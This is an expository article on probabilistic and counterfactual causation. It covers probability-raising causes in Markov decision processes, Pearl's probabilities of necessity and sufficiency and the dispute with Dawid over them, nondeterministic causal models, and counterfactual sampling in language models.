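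The definition also needs a suitable alternative for comparison. In another of Fenton-Glynn's examples, a patient's chance of recovery is 0.1 with no medicine, 0.9 with one dose and 0.5 with two doses. The doctor gives two doses and the patient recovers. Under the conditions above, the two doses are a cause because recovery would have been less likely with none. Yet many people would hesitate to call them a cause, since one dose would have been better. Fenton-Glynn's solution is to name the alternative, so that giving two doses rather than none caused the recovery, but giving two rather than one did not.

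He also allows the outcome to have an alternative. Suppose an untreated patient has a 0.8 chance of recovering slowly and a 0.1 chance of recovering quickly, while treatment reverses these figures. The chance of no recovery is 0.1 either way. If the doctor withholds treatment and the patient recovers slowly, withholding it caused a slow recovery rather than a quick one, but did not cause a slow recovery rather than none. Similarly, the question "Did driving at 50 miles per hour cause the crash?" is incomplete until the investigator specifies whether the comparison is with driving slower or faster.

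### Systems that mix chance with open choices

In Fenton-Glynn's model, every intervention has to yield a probability for the outcome. That is difficult when the outcome also depends on choices that nobody can assign probabilities to. Computer scientists often represent such systems as Markov decision processes, which have a finite set of states, including a starting state. Each state has a set of available actions, and each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. A run ends when it reaches a state with no actions, called a terminal state.

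A scheduler is a rule for making the choices: it picks the next action, possibly at random, based on the run so far. Under a given scheduler, only chance remains, so the system becomes a Markov chain, which moves from state to state with fixed probabilities.

*Foundations of probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes* (Baier, Piribauer and Ziemek, 2022) defines causes in these processes. It extends *On probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes* (2022), which the three wrote with Florian Funke. The effect is a set of terminal states, such as those in which a machine has failed, and a cause is a set of earlier states. Passing through the cause must raise the probability of the effect above its overall probability under every scheduler that has some chance of reaching the cause. The paper distinguishes two versions of this definition.

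- In a strict probability-raising cause, each state in the set raises the probability when it is the first state of the set that the run reaches.
- In a global probability-raising cause, the set raises the probability when taken as a whole.

One of the paper's examples, which has no choices, shows the difference between strict and global causes. Suppose a machine reaches state A with probability 1/3 and state B with probability 1/3. It always fails after A and fails a quarter of the time after B. Runs that avoid both states add 1/12 to the probability of failure, which is 1/2 overall. State A is a strict cause because 1 is greater than 1/2. State B alone is not a cause because 1/4 is less than 1/2. Together, A and B are a global cause, because the probability of failure after reaching either of them is (1/3 + 1/12) ÷ 2/3, or 5/8, which is greater than 1/2. They are not a strict cause, because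 B does not raise the probability of failure.

Strict causes help identify states that a system should avoid. Global causes are useful when a monitor cannot distinguish A from B, or when investigating whether the states under one agent's control, taken together, raise the probability of failure.

Choices make the conditions harder to meet because a cause must raise the probability of failure under every scheduler. In another example, an operator chooses between two actions at the start. The first always leads to failure. The second leads to state C half the time, and the machine fails in half of the runs that reach C. If the operator always takes the second action, the probability of failure is 1/4 overall and 1/2 after C, so C raises it. If the operator tosses a coin to choose the action, the overall probability is 5/8 but the probability after C is still 1/2, so C lowers it and is not a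 cause.

Baier and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement is fairly strong and often leaves a system with no causes. They suggest considering only schedulers that follow a given pattern. If log files examined after a failure show that the operator took the second action, C becomes a cause among the remaining schedulers.

The definition compares probabilities under the same scheduler, so it does not directly show what an action contributed. To measure that, Baier and colleagues make two copies of the system, one where the action must be taken and one where it can't be, and start in each with probability 1/2. In their example, the effect has a probability of 1/4 in the copy with the action and 1/8 overall, so the action raises it. The method does not work if the system can return to the state where the action was chosen.

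These causes are not necessarily actual causes. A run may pass through state A and then fail for an unrelated reason, and the definition includes no check like Fenton-Glynn's that the process was complete. Baier and colleagues leave identifying the causes of an effect in a particular run to future work.

### Finding causes and measuring how much they cover

A state can raise the probability of failure yet precede only a small share of failures. Baier and colleagues therefore borrow measures from statistics that treat a cause as a warning sign for the effect. Precision is the probability that the effect follows the cause. Recall is the probability that the cause came first, given that the effect occurred. The coverage ratio is the probability that the cause occurs and the effect follows, divided by the probability that the effect occurs without the cause. The f-score is the harmonic mean of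 precision and recall, which is low if either is low. The values for the machine with states A and B follow.

| Cause | Precision | Recall | Coverage ratio | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 2/3 | 2 | 0.80 |
| A and B | 5/8 | 5/6 | 5 | 0.71 |

Adding B covers more of the failures but gives false alarms, since three quarters of the runs that reach B do not fail. In a system with choices, Baier and colleagues judge a cause by the lowest recall, coverage ratio or f-score it has under any scheduler.

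Checking whether a given set is a strict cause takes polynomial time, so the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the system's size. For a single state, the algorithm first finds the lowest probability of the effect from that state under any scheduler. It then assumes this value whenever a run reaches the state and finds the highest probability of the effect from the start. The state is a cause if the first number is larger and not if it is smaller, and a tie needs a further check. For state C in the operator's example, the numbers are 1/2 and 1, so C is not a cause.

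Global causes are harder to check because the states in the set can compensate for each other. Baier and colleagues show that the problem is in coNP. This means that if a set is not a global cause, there is a short proof that a computer can verify quickly, though finding the proof may take much longer. They give a polynomial-time method for Markov chains and do not rule out one for the general case.

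Finding the best cause also seems harder for global causes than for strict ones. An algorithm can find a strict cause with the highest recall in polynomial time. For global causes, deciding whether any of them reaches a given recall is NP-complete, even in a Markov chain, and no polynomial-time method is known for such problems. Computing the recall, coverage ratio and f-score of a given cause of either kind takes polynomial time.

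*Probability-Raising Causality for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes with PAC Guarantees* (2025) relaxes the earlier assumption that the probabilities are known exactly, letting them depend on uncertain parameters. Its method looks for sets of states that may be causes and chooses those that maximize the guaranteed minimum probability that undesired runs pass through them. Removing any chosen set would lower that minimum.

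*Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) comes closer to addressing what caused a particular outcome. It describes its approach as different from that of Baier and colleagues because it keeps some circumstances the same in the actual and imagined worlds. Halpern and Pearl similarly hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle.

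## The probability that an event was the cause in a single case

The recovery rates in the drug trial described earlier give only a range for the probability that a treated patient who recovered would have stayed ill without the drug. Calculating that range requires exact definitions.

### Necessity and sufficiency

*Probabilities of causation* (Pearl, 1999) defines three probabilities for such questions. Let X be 1 for patients who took the drug and Y be 1 for patients who recovered. Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes a patient would have with and without the drug.

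- The probability of necessity is PN = P(Y(0) = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1). It is the probability that a patient who took the drug and recovered would have stayed ill without it.
- The probability of sufficiency is PS = P(Y(1) = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0). It is the probability that a patient who went without the drug and stayed ill would have recovered with it.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency is PNS = P(Y(1) = 1, Y(0) = 0). It is the share of all patients who would recover with the drug and stay ill without it.

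Everyone whom the drug would help either takes it and recovers, or goes without it and stays ill. The three probabilities are therefore linked:

PNS = P(X = 1, Y = 1) × PN + P(X = 0, Y = 0) × PS.

Necessity and sufficiency can differ widely. When someone strikes a match and a fire breaks out, the match and the oxygen in the room were both necessary, so each has a PN of 1. But striking a match would start a fire in almost any room, because rooms nearly always contain oxygen. Supplying oxygen where there was none would rarely start one, because somebody would also have to strike a match. Pearl thinks this difference in PS is why people attribute the fire to the match rather than the oxygen.

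PN is a poor guide when a backup exists, as with Suzy's and Billy's rocks. In a story Pearl credits to Suppes, a desert traveller has two enemies. One poisons the water in his canteen. The other, unaware of the poison, shoots the canteen and empties it, and the traveller dies of thirst. PN is 0 for both the poison and the shot, because either would have killed him without the other.

Pearl distinguishes the shot from the poison with a version of PS that uses the signs of dehydration found in the body. He assesses the shot by supposing that the traveller is alive and the canteen intact, in circumstances where a shot would leave him dehydrated. Firing would then kill him, so PS is 1, barring a rescue. Pearl assesses the poison by supposing that the traveller is alive with no poison in the canteen, in circumstances where he would become dehydrated even if someone added it. The traveller must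 then have lost his water to the shot and happened to meet rescuers, so poison would make no difference and PS is 0. Tian and Pearl (2013, first published in 2000) acknowledge in *Probabilities of Causation* that the basic versions of PN and PS are too crude for processes with several stages.

### Bounds from a randomised trial

Success rates alone do not determine PN. In another of Pearl's examples, you bet on heads, someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and you win. If the bookmaker pays whenever the bet matches the coin, a bet on tails would have lost, so PN is 1. If he ignores your bet and pays whenever the coin lands heads, a bet on tails would also have won, so PN is 0. Under both rules, bets on heads and bets on tails each win half the time.

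A randomised trial does put limits on PN. Let p be the recovery rate with the drug and q the rate without it. Tian and Pearl give these bounds:

max(0, p − q) ≤ PNS ≤ min(p, 1 − q).

Dividing all three parts by p gives the bounds for PN, and dividing them by 1 − q gives the bounds for PS. The upper limit holds because everyone the drug helps would recover with it and stay ill without it, so the people it helps cannot outnumber those who would recover with it or those who would stay ill without it. The lower limit holds because a share p of patients recover with the drug and at most a share q would have recovered anyway, so at least p − q recover only with the drug. Nobody can tighten these bounds without further data or assumptions, since every value between them fits some model that gives the same trial results.

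In the drug trial, p is 0.7 and q is 0.5, so PNS lies between 0.2 and 0.5. Dividing by 0.7 puts PN between about 29% and 71%. Dividing by 0.5 puts PS between 40% and 100%. Two imaginary populations with the same trial results lie at opposite ends of these ranges.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Recover only with the drug (helped) | 20% | 50% |
| Recover only without the drug (harmed) | 0% | 30% |
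| Always recover | 50% | 20% |
| Never recover | 30% | 0% |
| Recovery rate with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery rate without the drug | 50% | 50% |
| PN | 20/70, or 2/7 | 50/70, or 5/7 |
| PS | 20/50, or 40% | 50/50, or 100% |

Populations between these two are also possible. If the drug harms a share h of patients, it must help a share 0.2 + h to produce the same recovery rates, so PN is (0.2 + h)/0.7. This is more than one half when h is more than 0.15. To decide whether the drug "more probably than not" cured this patient, a court would have to know whether it harms more than 15% of patients.

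### Assuming that the drug harms nobody

Monotonicity is the assumption that the drug never keeps anyone ill who would have recovered without it. It sets h to 0, which leaves only population A and so selects the lower end of the range. PN then has a simple formula:

PN = (p − q)/p = 1 − 1/RR,

where RR is the relative risk, p divided by q. Here RR is 1.4 and PN is 2/7. Epidemiologists often call this ratio the attributable fraction. Tian and Pearl object to the name, because the ratio measures attribution only if there is no confounding and monotonicity holds, and the literature rarely states these assumptions.

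Without monotonicity, the ratio is still a lower bound on PN if there is no confounding. Courts have often required a relative risk above 2, which guarantees that PN is above 50%, before holding someone responsible for a disease. But a claimant can fail this test even though the exposure probably caused the disease. For example, the drug's relative risk of 1.4 would fail the test, although PN could be as high as 71%.

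Monotonicity is more plausible in some cases than in others. Pearl uses the example of leukaemia deaths among children in southern Utah after nuclear tests in Nevada, where there were 30 deaths among 69,160 children with high exposure to fallout and 16 among 59,026 with low exposure. If fallout protected nobody and there was no confounding, the probability that an exposed child who died would otherwise have survived is about 37.5%. The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland argued that radiation might conceivably benefit some people, since doctors use it to treat cancer. If it did, the probability could be anywhere from 37.5% to 100%.

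Researchers can instead assume a form of conditional independence to get a single value for PN. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) develops estimators for both approaches and warns that either assumption may fail in practice.

### Adding records of what patients chose

Records from outside a trial can narrow the range even if we don't assume monotonicity. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over the death of Mr. A, who had chosen to take a drug to relieve a symptom. In a trial, 16 of 1,000 patients given the drug died, compared with 14 of 1,000 not given it. The trial alone gives a lower bound of only 12.5% for PN. Among patients who made their own choice, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died.

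Of these 2,000 patients, 28 (1.4%) were non-users who died. In the trial, the death rate among patients who went without the drug was also 1.4%. People who would have avoided the drug anyway therefore account for all the deaths that occur without it, so nobody who would choose the drug would die without it. Since Mr. A chose it and died, PN is 100%.

This reasoning requires the trial and the records to cover the same kind of patients. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) consider this highly implausible because people who enter trials are seldom typical. They point to TARGET, an osteoarthritis trial that compared the drug lumiracoxib with naproxen in some centres and with ibuprofen in others. The protocols were nearly identical, yet the patients in the two parts differed in important ways at the start, and outcomes differed between the parts even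 among patients taking lumiracoxib. Such small differences matter in Mr. A's case. If 15 untreated patients in the trial had died instead of 14, the same formula would put the lower bound at 0.

Tian and Pearl's bounds assume nothing about how the variables affect each other. Knowing part of this causal structure can also tighten the bounds, as in *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026).

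### Dawid's objection

All these calculations assume that there is a fact about how a treated patient would have fared without treatment. Dawid has long argued that there may be no such fact. He and Senn add that even in a deterministic universe it is hard to accommodate a doctor's free decision about whether to treat, or the effects of conditions that arise after treatment. If they are right, there may be no true value, in which case the range from 29% to 71% does not express ignorance about one.

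Pearl replies that a counterfactual is a compact way of making predictions. Someone who measures the current through a resistor and the voltage across it can say that twice the current would have meant twice the voltage. They can't change the past current, but they can test the claim by doubling the current later, because the resistance stays the same. Counterfactuals about patients can be tested in the same way if the hidden factors behind their responses persist. Tian and Pearl think that genetic and physical traits are stable enough to make this assumption reasonable in medicine.

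Researchers can sometimes check for stable differences between people by giving everyone each treatment more than once. Dawid and Senn describe a study that did this to compare how well people absorbed two formulations of a drug. It found no evidence that relative absorption varied from person to person, and the average over everyone was a better guide than an individual's own measurements. Such a study is impossible when the outcome is death or a permanent cure.

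Pearl concedes that his reply does not cover quantum events, where the hidden factors neither persist nor become observable later. For these events, one could stop using counterfactuals, or leave out the hidden factors and use equations that give probabilities. He doubts that the second option would yield much insight, since "Laplace's illusion still governs human conception of cause and effect".

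### The dispute over personalised treatment

The disagreement sharpened when Scott Mueller and Pearl proposed using the probabilities of benefit and harm to choose treatments. As Dawid and Senn describe the proposal, doctors should ideally treat only people who would recover only if treated, because treatment is wasted on people whose outcome would be the same either way and harms those who would recover only without it. Dawid and Senn call the approach "dangerously misguided", and in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023) Dawid calls Pearl's analysis "utterly meaningless".

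In Mueller and Pearl's main example, 49% of patients in a trial recover with treatment and 21% recover without it, among both men and women. The trial alone implies that treatment helps between 28% and 49% of patients and harms between 0% and 21%. Adding records of patients who chose whether to take the treatment shows that it helps 28% of women and harms none, but helps 49% of men and harms 21%.

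The result for men follows from the same reasoning as in Mr. A's case. Men who choose treatment and recover make up 49% of all men, which is also the recovery rate when all men are treated. So no man who would decline treatment would recover with it. By a similar argument, no man who would choose treatment would recover without it.

| Men who would | Share of all men | Recover if treated | Recover if untreated |
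|---|---|---|---|
| Choose treatment | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Decline treatment | 30% | 0% | 70% |

Dawid and Senn would have a doctor treat a man whose preference is unknown, because 49% of men recover with treatment and only 21% without it. But a doctor who counted harm three times as heavily as benefit would not treat him, since the 49% chance of benefit is less than three times the 21% chance of harm. Applying that policy to all men would cut the recovery rate from 49% to 21%, and Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how this could be ethical. A defender could reply that killing a patient is worse than failing to save one. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) report in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* that some researchers interpret "first, do no harm" in this way.

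Sarvet and Stensrud say they promote neither approach, but they identify two drawbacks of giving extra weight to counterfactual harm. Such a policy will generally lead to more deaths, and nobody can evaluate it by observing its results, because patients almost never learn whether treatment harmed them in this sense.

Mueller and Pearl responded that a counterfactual approach is "vital for effective decision-making policies", because the trial's average effect would not reveal the harm to men. Sarvet and Stensrud's *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) answers that the comparison was unfair, since only the counterfactual analysis used the records of what patients chose. When both analyses use these records, the ordinary comparison of recovery rates also reveals the harm, and shows that it falls on men who would decline treatment. Doctors could identify these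 men simply by asking what they prefer. If every man received the treatment he preferred, 70% would recover.

Sarvet and Stensrud prove that this agreement holds in general. When trial data and records can properly be combined, they imply some counterfactual harm exactly when treatment lowers the average recovery rate among either those who would choose it or those who would decline it.

This is a strong argument that doctors can choose treatments without counterfactuals. It is weaker on attribution, because a doctor can use recovery rates to choose a treatment but can't tell from them what cured a particular patient. Sarvet and Stensrud suggest that malpractice cases could avoid counterfactuals if the law held a doctor liable only when a patient was certain to survive without the treatment and certain to die with it, since those two predictions would be enough to decide the case. But that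 standard is much stricter than "more probable than not", and few cases would meet it.

### Chances in place of fixed outcomes

A middle position keeps potential outcomes but makes them probabilistic. Each patient has one chance of recovery with treatment and another without it, and there need not be a fixed fact about what would have happened. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (Bynum, Perrett and colleagues, 2026) cites work on these stochastic counterfactuals by Greenland (1987), Robins and Greenland (1989), and Tyler VanderWeele and Robins (2012).

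According to Pearl, Robins and Greenland defined the probability of causation for an individual as

(chance with the cause − chance without it) / chance with the cause.

If every patient in the drug trial has a 0.7 chance of recovery with the drug and a 0.5 chance without it, this gives 0.2/0.7, or 2/7. That number equals the lower bound for PN, but it is the share of the patient's chance of recovery that the drug contributed. The probability that she would have stayed ill without the drug would be 50% if her outcomes with and without it were independent.

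On this view, a patient may have no fixed outcome without treatment, as Dawid argues, but we can still make statements about her as an individual. Doing so still requires assumptions, because a trial measures only average chances and patients may differ. Pearl reports that Robins and Greenland showed that the bounds on PN stay the same even if we assume that the drug improves every patient's chance of recovery, which is a weaker form of monotonicity.

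Bynum and colleagues connect the dispute over personalised treatment to the rigid assumptions behind deterministic counterfactuals. They also show how much an individual effect can differ from the average for similar cases, even when no real chance is involved. Using data on New York City public high schools, they simulated trials of a programme that affected how many students took college entrance exams. For a high percentage of schools, the programme's effect had the opposite sign from the average effect on schools with the same observed characteristics.

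### Ranking the causes of software failures

*Probabilities of Causation and Root Cause Analysis with Quasi-Markovian Models* (Laurentino, Cozman and colleagues, 2025) applied these bounds to outages in microservices, small programs that together run a larger service such as a website. The researchers built three artificial systems with yes-or-no variables, such as whether a database was slow, and hidden factors that could affect several components at once. They knew which components affected which, and they created ten failures with known root causes.

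Their method calculates bounds on PN, PS or PNS for each observed variable as a cause of the outage, then reduces each range to a single score, such as its lower end or midpoint. It works upstream from the outage and stops following a path when the score changes abruptly from one variable to the next. It then ranks the paths by their total scores, counting the variable at the head of each path twice. The method ranks whole paths because PN alone does not identify where a causal path begins. Lu and colleagues define a separate probability of root cause for the same reason.

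Laurentino and colleagues also tested two simpler measures that don't depend on what actually happened. Weak PN is the probability that there would be no outage if an intervention prevented the candidate cause. Weak PS is the probability of an outage if an intervention made the candidate cause occur.

| Measure | Root causes correctly identified, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| PN | 9 |
| PNS | 8 |
| PS | 6 |
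| Weak PN | 6 |
| Weak PS | 0 |

PN missed only one root cause, a surge in traffic, which was a hidden factor in the model. The method scores only observed variables, so it could not have identified the surge and instead selected a service crash further downstream. Weak PN takes much less computation, which may matter in a large system.

Ten artificial failures are too few to show whether PN or PNS performs better, and engineers investigating a real outage may not know the correct causal structure. The method also pools observations over time to find the cause of a recurring problem, so its success rate is weak evidence of how well PN would identify the cause of one isolated failure.

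## Causal models whose equations allow more than one outcome

The range of 29% to 71% for the drug trial comes from models in which hidden factors fix how each patient would fare with and without the drug. Beckers's nondeterministic causal models do not need such factors, because their equations can allow several outcomes. Beckers hopes this makes possible a compromise in the dispute over personalised treatment, in which Pearl's side could keep counterfactuals and Dawid's side would not have to accept determinism.

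### Equations that return a set

In a nondeterministic causal model, each equation turns the values of a variable's direct causes into a set of possible values:

Y ∈ f(direct causes of Y).

The set of values that an equation allows cannot be empty, so there is always some outcome. No variable can cause itself, directly or through other variables. Each model includes a graph with an arrow from every direct cause to its effect. If every set contains exactly one value, the model is an ordinary deterministic one.

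In Beckers's example of a condition that is always fatal without treatment, with T for treatment and R for recovery, the equation is

R = 0 if T = 0

R ∈ {0, 1} if T = 1.

A world assigns every variable a value that its equation allows. This model has three worlds: the patient is untreated and dies, is treated and dies, or is treated and recovers.

### "Would" and "might"

To find out what would have happened in some actual world if things had been different, Beckers takes three steps.

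1. Record what happened. For each variable, take the values that its direct causes actually had, and replace the set that the equation gives for them with the value that actually occurred. Leave the equation as it was for all other values of the direct causes. Beckers calls the result the actualized refinement.
2. Intervene, by replacing the equation of the variable in question with the imagined value.
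3. Find every world that the new equations allow in the same context. If an outcome occurs in all of them, it would have happened. If it occurs in at least one, it might have happened.

Suppose a patient went untreated and died. The first step leaves the equation for recovery unchanged, because death was already the only outcome it allowed without treatment. After the intervention sets T to 1, the equation allows both death and recovery. With treatment, she might have recovered or died. It is false that she would have recovered and false that she would have died, because the model contains no hidden fact that determines which would have happened.

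For a patient who took the treatment and recovered, the first step narrows the set of possible outcomes for treated patients from {0, 1} to {1}, so it is then true that she would recover with treatment. Without it she would have died, so the treatment passes the but-for test.

Later events also keep their actual outcomes if their direct causes stay the same. Suppose that patients who recover may or may not return to work within a month, and that their return depends directly only on their recovery. Our patient recovered and went back. If another drug might also have cured her, she goes back to work in every world where it does, because recovery has the same value as in the actual world. Beckers takes the idea from Lewis, who judged counterfactuals by the worlds most similar to the actual one.

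### Why the order of observing and intervening matters

In a deterministic model, recording what happened doesn't change the equations, because they already allow only one outcome. In a nondeterministic model, the result can depend on whether the recording comes before or after the intervention, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose a patient can take drug A or drug B, and either may or may not cure her. She takes A and recovers. If we record this first and then imagine that she had taken B instead, the equation still allows both recovery and continued illness. If we instead start by giving her B, we are running an experiment and can record only the result of B, for example that she stays ill.

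| Order | Outcomes allowed with A | Outcomes allowed with B |
|---|---|---|
| Observe that A cured her, then imagine B | Recovery | Recovery or illness |
| Give her B, then observe that she stays ill | Recovery or illness | Illness |

The two rows describe different histories. To combine them into the claim that A cures this patient and B does not, we would need a stable fact about how she responds, which the model does not include. An investigator therefore cannot find out what B would have done on the first occasion by trying it on her later, which is the kind of test Pearl's defence of counterfactuals relied on.

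### Worlds, contexts and models

Counterfactuals can also be evaluated with less information about what happened. Beckers distinguishes claims relative to a world, which fixes every variable; a context, which fixes only the background variables; and a whole model, which fixes none. If the example includes the strain of the infection as a background variable, treated patients with a susceptible strain may recover or die, while those with a resistant strain always die.

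| What we hold fixed | Possible outcomes if treated |
|---|---|
| World: susceptible strain, treated, recovered | Recovery |
| World: susceptible strain, untreated, died | Recovery or death |
| Context: susceptible strain | Recovery or death |
| Context: resistant strain | Death |
| Model alone | Recovery or death |

Beckers proves that recording what happened matters only for claims relative to a world. For the other two kinds of claim, one can intervene on the original equations and list the results. In a deterministic model without circular causes, the context determines the world, so claims relative to the context always agree with claims relative to the world. Beckers thinks this is why earlier writers did not notice the distinction. Root cause analysis needs claims relative to a world because it starts from an outcome that has occurred.

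### What the logic keeps and drops

Halpern and others worked out axioms from which one can derive every counterfactual statement that holds in all deterministic models. Beckers does the same for nondeterministic models and keeps most of the earlier axioms.

- Effectiveness: setting a variable to a value gives it that value.
- Composition: if an intervention would bring about two events, then also forcing the first of them to occur would not prevent the second.
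- At least one outcome: every intervention leaves some world possible.

The main axiom Beckers drops is that an intervention has at most one outcome. This axiom implies that the untreated patient either would have recovered with treatment or would not have. Philosophers call this principle conditional excluded middle, and it was the main target of Lewis's criticism of unique counterfactual outcomes. Beckers also drops a weaker version of the axiom, which requires a unique outcome only when an intervention fixes all variables or all but one. Even deterministic models with circular causes satisfy the weaker version.

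One form of uniqueness still holds for claims relative to a world. If nothing had been different, only the actual world could have occurred. This uniqueness does not hold for claims relative to a context, because the same context may lead to several worlds.

Composition implies a property that researchers in causal inference call consistency. For example, if a patient took a drug and recovered, she would also have recovered if an intervention had made her take it. Halpern and Spencer Peters had earlier proposed a more general kind of model, which lists the possible results of each intervention in each context. According to Beckers, composition fails in these models because no equations connect the results of one intervention with those of another.

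### Barbero's and Wysocki's alternatives

Halpern suggested in 2000 that equations might allow more than one value. He thought his results would extend to such equations in a "straightforward" way, though he had not checked the details. In *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws*, Fausto Barbero wonders whether the word "straightforward" discouraged other researchers.

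Barbero evaluates claims relative to a "team", which is a set of possible assignments of values to the variables. "Alice tossed a coin" describes two possibilities, heads and tails, and adding that it landed heads leaves one. Barbero uses teams because an intervention can turn one fully described situation into several. For example, if the coin in fact stayed in Alice's pocket, supposing that she tossed it gives two possibilities. Beckers finds it unclear what a team represents if it contains only some of the worlds compatible with a context.

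Barbero also keeps part of what actually happened. In one example, Bob tosses a coin on one planet while Alice stands still on another, and the coin lands heads. The coin should still have landed heads if Alice had jumped, so Barbero lets an intervention change only what is causally downstream of it. Beckers also keeps downstream events whose direct causes are unchanged. In the example of the patient who went back to work, Barbero's rule would allow her to recover with the other drug and stay at home.

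Beckers and Barbero differ most clearly when an intervention sets a variable to the value it already had. Suppose Alice tossed a coin and it landed heads. Beckers holds that it would have landed heads if she had tossed it, but Barbero allows that it might have landed tails. Barbero argues that an intervention cannot restore the actual world, since something from outside now makes Alice toss the coin, instead of whatever actually led her to do it. Beckers replies that this abandons consistency, and that Barbero's explanation of the example, which describes what happens if Alice tosses again, is a prediction about another toss.

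Beckers has the better case when the goal is to attribute an outcome to its causes. An investigator who wants to know why a treated patient recovered should not have to allow that the patient might have died on that occasion with the same treatment. Barbero's concern is reasonable when it matters how the intervention comes about, for instance if a nurse gives the drug at noon and the patient would otherwise have taken it at breakfast. But a modeller can add the time of the dose as a direct cause of recovery, and Beckers's rule then also allows a different outcome when the time changes.

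Tomasz Wysocki has proposed a third version, the underdeterministic framework. Beckers regards it as complementary because it evaluates claims relative to a whole model. One reason to leave out probabilities is that some phenomena may not have any. Barbero credits Wysocki with examples where assigning a probability distribution may even be mathematically impossible.

Beckers objects to Wysocki's account of direct causes. Wysocki counts one variable as a direct cause of another only if changing the first can change the set of possible values of the second. In the drug trial, patients may recover or stay ill whether or not they take the drug, so the drug would not be a direct cause of recovery, even though it raises the recovery rate from 50% to 70%. Beckers avoids this problem by letting the modeller decide which arrows to draw.

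### Adding probabilities

In the probabilistic version of Beckers's models, each equation gives a probability for every value instead of a set of possible values. To record what happened, one sets the probability of the actual outcome to 1 given the actual values of its direct causes. The probabilities given any other values of the direct causes stay the same.

In such a model, the treated patient who recovered had, before treatment, a 0.7 chance of recovery with the drug and a 0.5 chance without it. Once we know that she took the drug and recovered, the first probability becomes 1, but the second is still 0.5. If we then suppose that she had not taken the drug, we draw her outcome afresh from the untreated probabilities. The probability that she would have stayed ill without the drug, which is the probability of necessity (PN), is therefore 0.5.

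With p for the recovery rate with the drug and q for the rate without it, the general results are

PN = 1 − q = 0.5

PS = p = 0.7

PNS = p(1 − q) = 0.35,

where PS is the probability of sufficiency and PNS the probability of necessity and sufficiency. Each is now a single number, where the trial alone had given a range. The results match a population of fixed patient types in which the drug helps 35% and harms 15%. That is exactly the level of harm at which PN is one half, so a court that required "more probable than not" would face a tie. Under Beckers's reading, though, no patient belongs to any of these types before the outcome occurs.

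PN does not depend on p, which makes it a poor measure of how much the drug contributed. If the drug raised the recovery rate only from 50% to 50.1%, PN would still be 0.5. If the drug had no effect and the modeller removed its arrow to recovery, PN would fall to 0, because recovery would keep its actual value. A tiny change in the drug's effect, or a decision about whether to draw an arrow, can therefore change PN from 0.5 to 0. If we assume instead that the drug harms nobody, PN falls smoothly to 0 as the effect disappears.

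### When a fresh draw is justified

Drawing the outcome again at random assumes that the patient's actual recovery gives no information about what would have happened to her without the drug. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) defends this assumption only for models that are causally complete, meaning that they include everything that affects the outcome.

An invented example shows why this condition matters. Suppose there are two equally common strains. Patients with the first always recover, with or without the drug. Patients with the second recover 40% of the time with the drug and never without it. The overall recovery rates are still 70% with the drug and 50% without it, but a treated patient who recovered would have stayed ill without the drug only if she had the second strain. The probability of that is 0.2/0.7, or 2/7. A model that omits the strain gives 1/2, which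 is wrong for these patients. Few medical models are likely to be complete in this sense, and Beckers thinks the condition is easiest to meet for systems that people have built, such as computer programs and manufacturing processes.

Pearl's approach avoids the need for completeness by adding hidden variables, whose distribution we don't know, until everything is deterministic. Beckers objects that such variables may not correspond to anything real, even in a deterministic world. Suppose a system has three indivisible states, 1, 2 and 3, and each produces its own outcome. A modeller records only whether the system is in state 1. If it is not, the outcome could be that of state 2 or state 3.

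To make this model deterministic while keeping the modeller's variable, we would need a second variable that separates state 2 from state 3. But Beckers requires every combination of background values to be possible, so either value of the second variable would have to be possible in state 1 too. This would divide state 1, which we assumed has no parts.

Beckers rejects the objection that the modeller should have recorded all three states, arguing that nobody has a criterion for the right choice of variables that does not already assume determinism or something like it. Many useful variables, such as inflation or civil war, also have no agreed translation into finer physical states. The argument shows that nondeterminism can come from the choice of variables, even when no real chance is involved. But Beckers still has to assume completeness, so the argument does not establish that a fresh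 draw is right whenever a deterministic model is unavailable.

Several earlier writers had proposed treating the outcomes with and without a cause as independent. Dawid suggested it in 2000 for models that include every relevant factor, and Robins and Greenland made a similar assumption in their reply. Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil use a version of Russian roulette in which a person must spin and fire one of two guns, one with six chambers and the other with seven, each loaded with one bullet. Since each gun gets its own spin, the chance of surviving with the seven-chamber gun is 6/7 whether or not the person would have died with the six-chamber gun. Sainyam Galhotra and Halpern separately reached the same probabilities as Beckers by assuming that a variable's responses to different values of its direct causes are independent.

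### Language models and reused noise

Language models are a useful test case because their makers know how chance enters the output. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), samples one, adds it to the text and repeats. In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) asks what the output might have been if the prompt had been different.

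On Beckers's account, one can simply rerun the model with the changed prompt. Every token depends directly on all the text before it, so changing the prompt changes the direct causes of every output token, and nothing from the actual run carries over. In a Markov decision process, however, the next state depends only on the present state and action. If the imagined run reached a state and action that also occurred in the actual run, the actual next state could carry over.

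Two other research teams, led by Ivi Chatzi and Shauli Ravfogel, instead reuse the random numbers from the actual run. Building on work by Michael Oberst and David Sontag, they use Gumbel-max sampling, which adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. To simulate a different prompt, they change the probabilities but keep the random numbers, or infer the numbers' likely values from the token originally picked.

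The drug trial shows the difference this makes. Suppose a computer simulates each patient by drawing a number between 0 and 1, and the patient recovers if the number is below 0.7 with the drug or below 0.5 without it. A treated patient who recovered had a number below 0.7. If we keep that number and take the drug away, the probability that she stays ill is 2/7, because her number must lie between 0.5 and 0.7. If we draw a new number instead, the probability is 1/2. Gumbel-max sampling also gives 2/7 here, which is the lower end of the range from the trial.

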